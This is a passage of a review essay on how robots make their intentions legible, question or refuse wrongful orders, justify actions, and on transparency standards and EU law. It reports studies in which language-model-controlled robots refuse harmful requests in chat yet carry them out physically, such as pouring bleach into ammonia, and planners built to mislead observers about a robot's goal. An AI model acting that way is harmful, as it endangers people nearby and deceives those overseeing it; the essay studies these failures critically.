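Moderate exaggeration, with the cap at 40 on the study's cost scale, scored best. Raising the cap further, even to 320, did not lower scores significantly. However, people watching the widest detour either guessed at the very start or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path had confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the widest detour were less confident in their guess than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading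 for neither goal.

The cap limits how strange a path looks, but it doesn't ensure that the path is safe. In one of their examples, the legible path runs much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because passing close to it distinguishes one goal from the other. A care robot that skimmed past a resident's feet to show a visitor where it was going would make the resident less safe.

### Planning for what people will believe

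Other researchers have applied these ideas to whole plans, such as a series of errands. A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects the robot to do. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe robots that keep a model of the task and an estimate of how a person pictures the robot and its task. When the two differ, the robot can conform to the person's expectations or change them by explaining.

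Conforming to an observer's expectations can be the wrong choice, as the corridor example shows. The visitor assumes that the floor is dry and that a robot should make way for old people. The most explicable action is therefore to move aside, but then the resident slips. Explicable plans make sense when people's expectations are sound, or when little depends on them, such as which side of a corridor to use, but they are dangerous when the robot knows something important that the observer does not.

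Observer-aware planning is a more general method, in which the robot earns a reward that depends on what an observer will come to believe. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended a framework that Miura and Zilberstein had proposed in 2021, so that it covers observers who see only part of what happens. The planner simulates the observer and updates her beliefs after each thing she can see. Designers get different behaviour by changing the reward:

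- **Legible:** the robot loses reward for any difference between her belief about its goal and the truth.
- **Explicable:** it loses reward according to how likely she thinks it is that the robot is moving at random.
- **Predictable:** it loses reward according to the chance that her guess about its next move, or next position, is wrong.

One simulated maze had three possible goals, and the observer could see the robot only while it crossed a single row of squares. When the robot's goal was the left-hand one, the legible planner sent it to the leftmost visible square and had it step out of sight and back several times before continuing. The explicable planner sent it through the middle square. This would have been a sensible route to any of the three goals, so the robot looked purposeful, but the observer couldn't tell which goal it was heading for.

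Each move carried a small penalty. Compared with the most efficient route, legibility raised the total penalty from 0.13 to 0.15 for the left-hand goal and from 0.11 to 0.18 for the middle one, while explicability did not raise it. When predictability was the only reward, the robot in another maze could stay in a hidden corridor for ever, repeating the same downward move and never reaching its goal. The simulated observer predicted each move correctly but was mistaken about where the robot was. Lepers and colleagues fixed this by adding the penalty for each move back into the reward.

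The only observer of these mazes was simulated. A person who saw a robot go in and out of a doorway several times might well think it was faulty, much as people who watched the dot take the widest detour suspected that it was going nowhere in particular.

Planners also differ in how they represent what an observer can see. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes a planner for robot waiters that estimates which way a customer's head is turned and ignores any part of the path outside a 120-degree field of view. It also favours routes that stay within that field and look unlike routes to other people. This is useful in a restaurant, but the visitor in the corridor can't see the water even though she is looking straight at the robot.

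In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström imagine a case closer to the observer's situation. A robot searches a gas-filled building while a commander outside follows it on a map that doesn't show the obstacles it has detected. To make its destination clear to her, the robot plans a route that stays away from the other rooms on her map, even though this takes it over some of the obstacles. The robot allows for the fact that she doesn't know about the obstacles, but does nothing to inform her of them.

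Their method uses ordinary planning software to produce up to 200 plans for the same goal, estimates what an observer would infer from each, and picks the plan with the best balance of legibility and length. They tried it on nine standard sets of problems, each problem with four possible goals. When they ignored length and assumed an observer who sees every action, the results varied widely. In a kitchen, the chosen plan was 1.43 times as legible as the shortest plan and 26% longer. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, it was 2.44 times as legible but more than six times as long, because the robot could repeat pointless loops that hinted at its goal. In a set about detecting intruders, legibility did not improve. With a strong penalty on length, the plans were about as short as possible, but the average gain in legibility fell to 1%.

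The observers were again simulated, so we can infer little from a score of 2.44 about how much clearer a person would find the plan. The drawbacks are more certain, since a plan six times as long does take more steps. If a robot is protecting somebody from a fall, even a modest delay could make it act too late.

A robot can also reveal something other than its own goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot share control of a movement, and the robot moves in a way that shows what it has inferred the person's goal to be and how confident it is. The framework of Lepers and colleagues is broader and covers anything about the situation that the observer can't see. In principle, a designer could reward the care robot for getting the visitor to believe that the floor is wet. The robot might roll to the edge of the puddle and stop before turning to block the resident. This would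 work only if the visitor was considering a hazard as a possible explanation, and nobody seems to have tried it.

### What people make of it

Legible movement can help people who are working with a robot. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, made the work more fluent and increased measures such as trust or comfort. Persiani and Hellström describe a 2015 collaboration study by Dragan and others, in which participants preferred legible movements to predictable ones and to ones that only avoided obstacles.

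But people's understanding of a robot can differ from their trust in it. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed each of 210 people ten short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. With no signal, people predicted correctly about 14% of the time. This rose to about 44% when the robot leaned, gestured or crouched, and to about 58% with lights, 82% with spoken phrases and 88% with written ones.

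Trust did not differ significantly between any of these conditions, and people were slightly less confident in their predictions after watching the body movements than after no signal. The comparison was somewhat unfair to movement, because the researchers had not optimised the movements for legibility and a video with clear captions may favour text. Still, a care robot that can talk should probably say "wet floor ahead" before it tries to signal with subtle movements. However, the phrases in the study announced an action, such as turning left, without giving a reason for it.

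The best evidence that making a robot's goal clear isn't enough comes from a corridor experiment in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026). In it, 45 people walked back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Each person encountered five versions of the robot's software. One made the robot's destination as clear as possible. Three made clear which side it would pass on, with one choosing the side at random and the other two adapting to the walker. The fifth included nothing to make the robot's motion legible. Participants rated competence and discomfort from 1 to 9, and the researchers used the recorded paths to calculate the robot's share of the effort to avoid a collision.

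| What the movement was meant to show | Competence | Discomfort | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 9% |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 2.53 | 14% |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 18% |
| Passing side, adapted to the walker (first method) | 5.66 | 2.30 | 19% |
| Passing side, adapted to the walker (second method) | 5.75 | 2.52 | 23% |

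The version that showed its destination had the worst average on both ratings. It was not significantly worse than the version with no legibility term, but people found it significantly less competent than either adaptive version. The hallway had only two ends and the robot always headed for the opposite one, so people already knew where it was going. They objected to how it moved around them, complaining that it "ignored my location" and took the path they were on.

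The random version signalled its side early, and people walked more smoothly beside it than beside the version with no legibility term, even though it went against the usual side about half the time. But they rated it no better. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive versions both signalled clearly and made room for the walker, and that these effects are hard to separate. Participants may have liked the adaptive versions partly because the robot made room for them.

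In a second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They still walked more smoothly beside the robot with the second adaptive method than beside one with no legibility term, but their ratings of the versions no longer differed significantly. A robot's movement can therefore help people without improving their opinion of it, so questionnaires alone may not show whether a robot is behaving well.

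### The same movement for different reasons

Unlike the permissibility tests, these planners include a model of what the visitor will conclude about the care robot, but the model mostly covers the robot's goals. If the visitor is unsure whether the robot is trying to get past the resident or to stop her, a legible robot would quickly make it obvious that it was trying to stop her. The visitor would then object sooner and with more confidence, so legibility would widen the gap between whether the action is permissible and whether it looks permissible.

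A designer could try adding the robot's reasons to the things the observer is guessing. Suppose the visitor thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot is protecting the resident from something and a 70% chance that it is bullying her. Either reason would lead the robot to roll into her path and stay there. The movement is equally efficient for both, so the formula leaves the probabilities at 30% and 70%, however clearly the robot moves.

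A robot's movement can reveal its reason only if a different reason would have led to a different movement. A protective robot would stop the resident only from going round the corner, whereas a bullying one would presumably get in her way whichever direction she chose. If the care robot backed off as soon as she turned round, an attentive visitor might begin to suspect that the corner was the problem. But the resident would have to turn round and the visitor would have to stay and watch, and a spoken warning would be far quicker. Neither the movement nor the warning would satisfy a visitor who already understands that the robot is keeping her aunt away from the water, but thinks her aunt may cross it if she likes.

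A robot can also use the same mathematics to hide its goal. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) define an illegibility score equal to 1 minus the legibility score, so the same planner can be used to raise either one. In the example with the cups, if the robot's hand began with a mirror image of the exaggerated path, the observer would give the true cup a probability of only 0.11 after one second. Their planner gives each observer a weight between −1 and 1, positive for those who should understand the robot and negative for those it should mislead or avoid. They tested it only on simulated observers. They mention military operations and games as settings for concealment, but a nursing home could use the same weights to make a robot's goal clear to its staff and mislead visitors about it.

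None of the planners described here combines a model of the observer with a test of whether an action is morally permissible. Two other planners come fairly close. Goyal and colleagues mention one by Geldenbott and Leung that links legibility to a fair division of the effort of avoiding a collision. Yammanuru and colleagues mention one by Dadvar and others that chooses what to communicate while keeping the probability of a collision below a limit. Fairness and safety are ethical matters, but how to divide the effort of avoiding a collision is a much narrower question than when a robot may stand in somebody's way.

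Combining the two would be fairly easy in principle. Software like HERA, which tests actions against moral principles, could first discard every impermissible action, and the planner could then choose the most legible of the rest. The permissibility test should come first because, if legibility were just another term in the sum, a large enough gain in clarity could outweigh a risk to the resident, as with the path that runs close to the obstacle. Testing for permissibility first would also rule out misleading paths if the chosen principle forbids deception. HERA's utilitarian test might not rule them out, since it permitted the lie that got Mr Smith to exercise.

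## A robot that questions or refuses a wrongful order

A robot's words, like its movements, can mislead people about what it is willing to do, even when it only asks a question. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, imagine a robot that knows two people named Sean. When someone tells it to punch Sean, it asks whether to punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. Its rules forbid it to punch anybody, and the question harms no one, but anyone listening would think the robot was about to hit one of them.

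### Why the robot asks before it checks

The question comes from the order in which the software processes speech. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, worked with DIARC, the only robot architecture they knew of that could both reason about morality and ask for clarification. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, describes how it dealt with a spoken order:

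1. It turned the sound into text, and the text into a logical formula.
2. It worked out what the speaker wanted. "Can you get the ball?" is normally a request for the ball, although it has the form of a question about ability.
3. It searched for the people and objects that the words referred to.
4. If it found a single match for each, it checked whether obeying would involve a forbidden action or state.

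If the third step produced two matches, the robot asked which one the speaker meant and ran the moral check only after the speaker answered. This saves time and is harmless when the choice is between two cups. With the two Seans, the robot would refuse as soon as the speaker chose Sean Bailey, but this refusal would not show whether it was prepared to punch Sean McColl.

Jackson explains the false impression using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people expect each other to ask only for information that is relevant and needed. A robot that will refuse in either case has no need to ask, so when a robot does ask, listeners assume it would obey in at least one case.

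A permissibility test on actions can't catch this, because punching is on the list of forbidden actions and asking a question isn't.

### What people thought after the question

In their first experiment, Jackson and Williams asked 60 people in the United States to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. About half then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether to destroy the left or the right one. The rest imagined the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

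The exchange about destroying a computer made people think the robot was more likely to consider destroying one permissible, and they also considered doing so more permissible themselves. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if the groups differ than if they don't, and researchers often call anything above 100 decisive. The Bayes factors were about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for people's own.

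The second experiment used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, and kept the answers of 58 people. They watched someone else tell Pepper either to inspect a computer or to knock it over, and Pepper asked which computer. Both ratings again rose more after the destructive order, by about one standard deviation, with Bayes factors of 331 and 310. The effect was about as large as when people imagined giving the order themselves, so a visitor who overhears such a question may be affected too.

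These experiments do not isolate the effect of the robot's question, because the two groups also heard different orders. Jackson acknowledges that the order itself may have changed people's minds. When a polite colleague in a laboratory asks a robot to knock over a computer, an onlooker might reasonably suppose that the computer is broken.

It is also unclear what people inferred. Jackson suggests they may have concluded that damaging important equipment was acceptable, that the robot thought the computers were unimportant, or that its maker had a good reason to let it knock things over. Only the first conclusion would weaken a moral norm. With the others, people would still hold the norm but be mistaken about the computers or the robot's maker.

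Either way, people's judgements of what is acceptable are less stable than they looked in the earlier experiments, because a robot can change them by speaking. This is a problem for a robot that learns right and wrong from people's praise and disapproval, as HERA can. If its own questions have made people more lenient, it will take their leniency as evidence that the action is fine.

### Checking every meaning first

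Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, moved the moral check forward. When an order has several possible meanings, the software now makes a temporary copy of the robot's model of the world for each one and simulates carrying it out. It rejects any meaning that would require something forbidden or something the robot can't do. What the robot says depends on how many meanings are left:

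- If there are none, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.
- If there is one, it announces that it assumes the speaker meant this and begins.
- If there are several, it asks the speaker to choose, mentioning only those.

In Jackson and Williams's demonstration, a simulated robot is forbidden to destroy anything or to fetch a fragile vase. When someone tells it to destroy "the notebook" and there are two, one red and one green, it refuses to destroy either. When someone tells it to get "the vase", it says it will fetch the plastic one but can't fetch the fragile one. Assuming that the speaker meant the plastic vase gives them the benefit of the doubt at little moral risk, because the robot has already checked that fetching it is permissible. The robot may still bring the wrong vase if there is a third one it can't see, so Jackson and Williams suggest that it ask for confirmation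 when a mistake would be serious.

They tested the repair with 80 people, who watched a video of a man alone in an office with Pepper. The man says he deserves a bonus and tells the robot to steal the cash box. With the old software, Pepper asks whether he means the green or the red one. With the new software, it replies that it can't steal either, because stealing is forbidden.

People who saw the new reply found it more appropriate (Bayes factor about 7,700) and the robot more intelligent (about 800). Unsurprisingly, since the reply said that stealing was forbidden, they were also less inclined to think the robot would consider the theft permissible (about 12,900). Most importantly, they considered the theft less permissible themselves, though the evidence for this was weaker (18.7).

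This result is better evidence that the robot's reply matters than the results of the computer experiments, because both groups heard the same order. But nobody rated the theft before watching, and no group saw the robot stay silent, so the old software's question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the new software's refusal may have strengthened it. The video of the old software also stopped before the robot could refuse to steal the box the man chose. Jackson expects that including this refusal would have narrowed the difference between the groups but not removed it.

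The repair is impractical for an order such as "take the thing to the place", which could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate or list aloud. The check also covers only ambiguity about which person or object the speaker means. If the speech recogniser transcribes "brake" as "break", the check never receives the correct word, although the same method would work if the recogniser passed on both words.

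### Too harsh or too mild

The repaired robot refuses more often, so it has to refuse well. Linguists call the public self-image that people want to protect "face". Negative face is a person's claim to act freely, and positive face is their wish for others to approve of their character and desires. An order threatens the recipient's negative face. A refusal on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, because it implies that they wanted something bad. Speakers can reduce either kind of face threat by being indirect.

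Jackson, Williams and Ruchen Wen tested whether a robot's refusal should threaten a person's face, or public self-image, more when the request is worse. In their videos, the robot Pepper teaches two students the board game Battleship. One leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper either asks a pointed question, such as whether the student is sure he should be asking, or rebukes him, saying that he shouldn't ask and that it's wrong. All 58 participants saw the four combinations of request and reply, and rated the harshness of each reply from "not enough" to "too much".

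| | Pointed question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| The student wants a hint | About right | Too harsh |
| The student wants to know what is in the wallet | Too mild | About right |

The evidence was overwhelming for the rebuke about the hint (a Bayes factor of about 89,000) but weak for the mild reply about the wallet (2.7). A follow-up with 118 people and the smaller NAO robot found clear evidence of both mistakes (p < 0.001 for each), so a refusal can evidently be too mild as well as too harsh.

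Replies that were too harsh did more harm than replies that were too mild. In the first study, the robot's likeability fell clearly only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint, and Jackson recommends erring on the mild side. The choice of reply did not meaningfully change how permissible people thought it would be for the robot to obey. So a robot can safely answer an immoral order with a question, as long as the question challenges the order instead of asking for details.

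A robot that refuses in proportion to the offence has to assess how serious the offence is, and people may disagree about that. In earlier unpublished tests, opinions about whether the robot could permissibly give the hint were spread roughly evenly across the scale. Some participants may have found the rebuke too harsh because they thought the student had done nothing wrong.

The care robot could face the same difficulty with the visitor in the corridor. Suppose she tells it to get out of her aunt's way. If she doesn't know about the water, a rebuke would be absurd, and the robot should refuse by telling her about the water. If she knows but still wants the robot to move, she will find even a mild reproach insulting, because she sees nothing wrong with her order.

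The follow-up also varied the robot's apparent gender through its name, its voice and the colour of its subtitles. After a rebuke, men tended to like the male robot more and the female robot less, although direct comparisons between individual conditions were not significant. The experiment tested many combinations of gender, request and reply, so this finding needs to be replicated. If it is, designers should be careful about using it. Matching a refusal to the seriousness of an offence is defensible, but making a robot more deferential because it has a woman's voice would pander to prejudice.

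### Learning when to disobey

Jackson and Williams's robot works from a list of forbidden things. In December 2025, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, presented a benchmark for robots that have to judge risk for themselves. In their Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulated robot receives a series of orders without knowing exactly how dangerous each one is. It can obey, ask for clarification, propose a safer alternative or refuse, and there are four kinds of refusal:

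- a plain refusal;
- a refusal with a neutral explanation;
- an empathic refusal, which expresses concern that someone could get hurt;
- a constructive refusal, which offers another way to do the job.

The simulation keeps running scores for the person's trust and mood, based on ratings from 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. They read ten short scenarios, such as a supervisor telling a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused but offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. People rated the refusals that offered an alternative as safest and the empathic refusals as most empathic.

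These ratings show that people trust a robot more when it tactfully refuses a clearly dangerous order than when it obeys. Nobody rated a plain refusal, so the tact may not be what raised trust. Every request was also clearly risky, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot refuses a reasonable order.

Kuzmenko and Shvai then trained robots by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They tested four versions, first with the kinds of simulated people each had trained on, then with unfamiliar ones under harder conditions, such as noisier estimates of risk. The harm figures below are the percentage of risky orders that the robot obeyed with a harmful result. Trust is scored from 0 to 1.

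| Version | Harm, familiar | Harm, harder | Trust, familiar | Trust, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| With a memory of earlier events | 1.9% | 11.4% | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Unable to obey when risk is high | 1.3% | 8.3% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| With a limit on total harm | 1.5% | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.46 |

All four did far better than a robot that always obeyed, which caused harm on 70% of risky orders. The abstract says that blocking obedience at high risk "eliminates" unsafe compliance, but in the results the rate fell only to 1.3%, and to 8.3% under the harder conditions. These figures slightly understate how often the robots obeyed dangerous orders, because they count only the cases where harm followed.

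Removing the options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative worsened the results most. Harm from the standard version rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and its refusals matched the justified ones much less closely. In the simulation, asking halves the robot's uncertainty about the risk. Jackson and Williams's experiments suggest that asking can also have social drawbacks, but the benchmark doesn't model what a question implies.

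Trust can also be too high. Kuzmenko and Shvai set a balanced level of trust at about 0.7 and penalised the robots when trust was far from it in either direction. By this standard, people trusted all four versions too much under familiar conditions and too little under the harder ones.

A deeper problem is that the benchmark decides whether a refusal is justified by comparing the true risk with a threshold that changes with the person's trust and mood. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust raises the threshold and so encourages refusal, but a robot that refuses when risk exceeds the threshold would refuse less often as the threshold rose. Whichever way trust moves the threshold, whether a robot should refuse to carry boiling oil near children would depend partly on how the person giving the order felt about the robot. A robot has good reason to adapt the wording of a refusal to the person's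 mood, but mood is a poor basis for deciding whether to refuse.

### Robots that run on language models

Chatbots refuse many harmful requests. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven leading language models would also refuse harmful orders when controlling a two-armed robot. One order was openly violent, to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The other four sounded like chores, such as putting a can on a burner when the can held compressed air, or pouring two containers into a cup when their labels read ammonia and bleach.

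When a user named the objects and asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled a simulated robot's grippers using camera images, they refused 19% of the time. On the real robot, six of the models controlled the grippers the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused in 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

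The models often failed to recognise an object or to reason about what would happen to it, but missing information can't explain the whole difference. When Sun and colleagues described the robot and its surroundings in text and asked for a plan, the models refused in 68 of 70 samples to put a lithium power bank in water. They never refused when they had the same list of objects and controlled the simulated grippers. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of them.

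These models sound principled in conversation and then do the harmful thing, whereas Jackson and Williams's robot sounded willing to do wrong but would have refused. A nursing home manager who tested such a robot by asking what it would do could be badly misled. Someone watching it work might not be alarmed either, because putting a can on a stove looks like helping with dinner.

Sun and colleagues measured whether the models refused, and no experiment seems to have asked people to judge refusals by a robot that runs on a language model. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. The refusals were mostly explicit and strongly moralising. For most models, the stated reason was that the request was wrong, rather than that company rules forbade it or the model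 was unable to comply. The models softened refusals mainly by offering a safer alternative, and less by trying to spare the user's feelings.

Li and colleagues worry that this tone could shame or provoke people in sensitive situations, though they analysed only the wording, not users' reactions. All the requests were harmful, so a stern answer may often have been proportionate. The Battleship experiments suggest that somebody who wanted a hint would react badly to the same tone from a robot.

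### Ethics or manners?

*On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, by Jackson and Williams, argues that a robot's phrasing can matter as much as its message, even if the robot would never carry out a wrongful order. People treat robots that talk as members of the community, so these robots can help to shape its norms. If someone tells a robot to break a woman's phone and it asks whether to break Shauna's or Leah's, people who hear the question may come to think that breaking a phone is more acceptable.

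This reply works well for requests for clarification. Even if no norm changes, the robot's question gives people a false belief about what it will do, and they may act on that belief, for example by keeping a safe robot away from a resident who needs it. The reply works less well for the tone of a refusal. In the Battleship study, a rebuke and a pointed question left people with the same view of what was permissible and differed mainly in how the robot came across. Tone is much closer to a matter of manners, although people may stop using a robot that keeps offending them.

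The claim about norms also needs stronger evidence. Jackson and Williams measured what people said a few moments after reading or watching an exchange, so they don't know how long the change lasts or whether it affects what anyone does. They also admit that they didn't compare the robot with a human who asked the same question. A laboratory assistant who asked which computer to knock over might shift people's judgement just as much. Even so, robots could affect more people, because a manufacturer could install the same faulty dialogue software in thousands of them.

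## Justifying an action afterwards: reasons, records and rules

The visitor in the corridor might change her mind if the care robot told her why it was blocking her aunt. An explanation gives the causes of the robot's action, such as "My sensors detected a hazard, so I moved into the path." A justification gives grounds for thinking the action right or allowed, such as "There is water round the corner. I may stand in a resident's way for a minute to prevent a fall, and I have called a nurse." Even a true explanation might not reassure the visitor, because a badly programmed robot could give the same one for trapping her aunt against a wall.

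### Justifications and explanations compared

Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, compared justifications with mere explanations in three experiments with 3,596 participants. They start from the fact that norms often conflict, so a robot may have to break one norm to follow another, and some people will disapprove whatever it does. Justifications, which named the norms and values that the robot's action upheld, reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who directly disagreed with the action.

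Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still think it can make trustworthy decisions in general. We treat colleagues in much the same way. If someone votes against your proposal for a decent reason, you may think the vote was wrong but still trust them with the next decision. A justification can therefore soften observers' judgement of the robot without persuading them that its action was right. A visitor who objects on principle might still believe that the robot should have moved, but no longer want it out of the building.

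The later experiments replicated the first and extended it to other cases, but the same researchers ran all of them, and nobody else seems to have repeated them yet. The participants also received the robot's reasons, which are hard to convey to people watching a robot in a corridor.

Software can already produce answers of this kind. In an example from *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), a person asks a robot why it did not leave a shop while holding everything, and the robot begins by describing the steps this would have involved. In a user study, people found the system's answers more intelligible than two alternative versions (p < 0.001 for both). Ratings of trust in the robot "to obey norms in a principled way" also differed across the three groups (p = 0.005), but the system's advantage over one alternative fell just short of significance (p = 0.060).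 The version people saw affected intelligibility more than trust, accounting for about 25% of the variation in intelligibility and 12% of the variation in trust.

*REX* (2024) found a similar benefit from giving reasons when a robot runs into a problem and changes its plan. People trusted a robot more when it dealt with the problem and explained itself than when it did nothing. Among the robots that dealt with the problem, people gave higher trust and satisfaction scores to those that described the reasoning behind the conflict and the repair than to those that only named the type of conflict.

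### Why an apology may be the wrong answer

Most research on what a robot should say after losing someone's trust concerns mistakes. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises this work as showing that explanations, apologies and promises to improve are the most effective responses. Detailed explanations work better than generic ones, and better still with an apology. *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (2025) cites a review with mixed results, and reports that no strategy fully repaired trust in a robot's integrity or restored trust to its original level. However, the robot kept committing new violations, so people had little time to recover from each one. The two summaries are compatible, because even the most effective response can leave trust lower than it was.

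The standard advice does not suit the corridor case well. The robot did nothing wrong by the home's rules, so apologising for blocking the way would admit a fault it had not committed and might confirm the visitor's suspicions. It could still say sorry for the inconvenience, as a nurse would. Promising not to do it again would be worse, because at the next puddle the robot would have to break the promise or let somebody slip. *Oops, I Did It Again* reports an experiment where trust fell further when a robot made a promise and then failed again than when it had not responded to its first failure.

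In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation by a robot in a laboratory. Failures of integrity did more damage to people's moral trust in the robot, while failures of competence affected their trust in its performance. After both kinds of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did. The study did not include justifications, and no laboratory study seems to have compared them with explanations using a physical robot. Such a test would be valuable because a robot that justifies its action, like one that denies a failure, refuses to accept that it did wrong, and someone standing in front of it might hear the justification as an excuse.

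Timing probably matters too. *Temporal Trust Recovery* had its robot explain itself during the violation instead of afterwards, partly because earlier work by Nayyar and Wagner had found that well-timed explanations increase trust. The care robot also has a simpler reason to speak while it is blocking the path, since the visitor may be gone a minute later.

### A flight recorder for robots

A robot can also keep a record for people who ask questions later. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry a device like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state. According to Genethique's *An ethical black box urgently required for robots*, which summarises a newspaper report from the time, the box would record the robot's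 movements, its decisions and the basis for them, and what its cameras and microphones pick up. In the corridor example, the box would ideally show when the robot detected the water, where it expected the resident to walk and when it called the nurse.

Winfield and Jirotka want the box mainly so that investigators can find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and who was responsible. They also argue that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it. Any such trust would have to come indirectly, from people knowing that somebody competent can check the records. This is because a bystander would understand little of the time-stamped sensor readings, and a nursing home could hardly let visitors browse recordings of its residents.

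The record is also least likely to help when the robot has done well. If the care robot keeps the resident off the water, no accident happens and no investigator opens the box, so the visitor still believes that she saw a robot bully her aunt. The box would help only if she complained and the manager could get someone to read the record. Genethique adds that a robot might use the same device to tell users in simple language why it acted. That would help the visitor more in the corridor, if she counts as a user.

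### What IEEE 7001 offers each audience

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes technical standards, has tried to specify who should be able to learn what about autonomous systems. It published its transparency standard for these systems, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the same structure in the published version.

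These are the draft's levels for two of the audiences, in shortened form and for robots only:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
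| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on each other. The users' levels don't, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having an interactive manual.

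For the public, the first level requires that people are unlikely to mistake the robot for anything else and that it identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Further levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, since it may well record people nearby. With these measures, the visitor could learn that she is looking at a robot and that it may be filming her. The function that would tell her why it is blocking her aunt is part of the scale for users. Winfield and colleagues also suggest public debates, documentaries and balanced journalism to improve the public's understanding of robots, which could teach her a good deal about care robots in general but would not tell her about the puddle.

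Even the users' "why" function may not provide a justification. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to "the causes of some action, decision or behavior", in a form meaningful to the recipient. The answer "My fall-prevention routine detected a hazard" would probably meet that definition, but Phillips and Malle's results suggest that it would reduce disapproval less than an answer naming the value at stake.

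One of the draft's worked examples resembles the corridor case. A fictional company, nextVac, is designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and elder-care homes. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, with lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing. It leaves out the "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours. It chooses level 3 for investigators, so the log will contain decisions but not the reasons for them. This seems sensible for a vacuum cleaner, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that weighs a resident's safety against her freedom, because nobody could find out from the robot how it had weighed them.

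A manufacturer could make that choice and still comply, because the draft requires only level 1 for a single audience. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. They want manufacturers to give the level for each audience, guided by an assessment of the ethical risks.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, includes a legal duty to give reasons. The duty applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond appropriately to people through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is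 going to do and why".

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Union amended it in July 2026 as part of a wider revision of its AI rules, but did not change this duty or the starting date. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment, which also takes effect in Northern Ireland, gives the same date.

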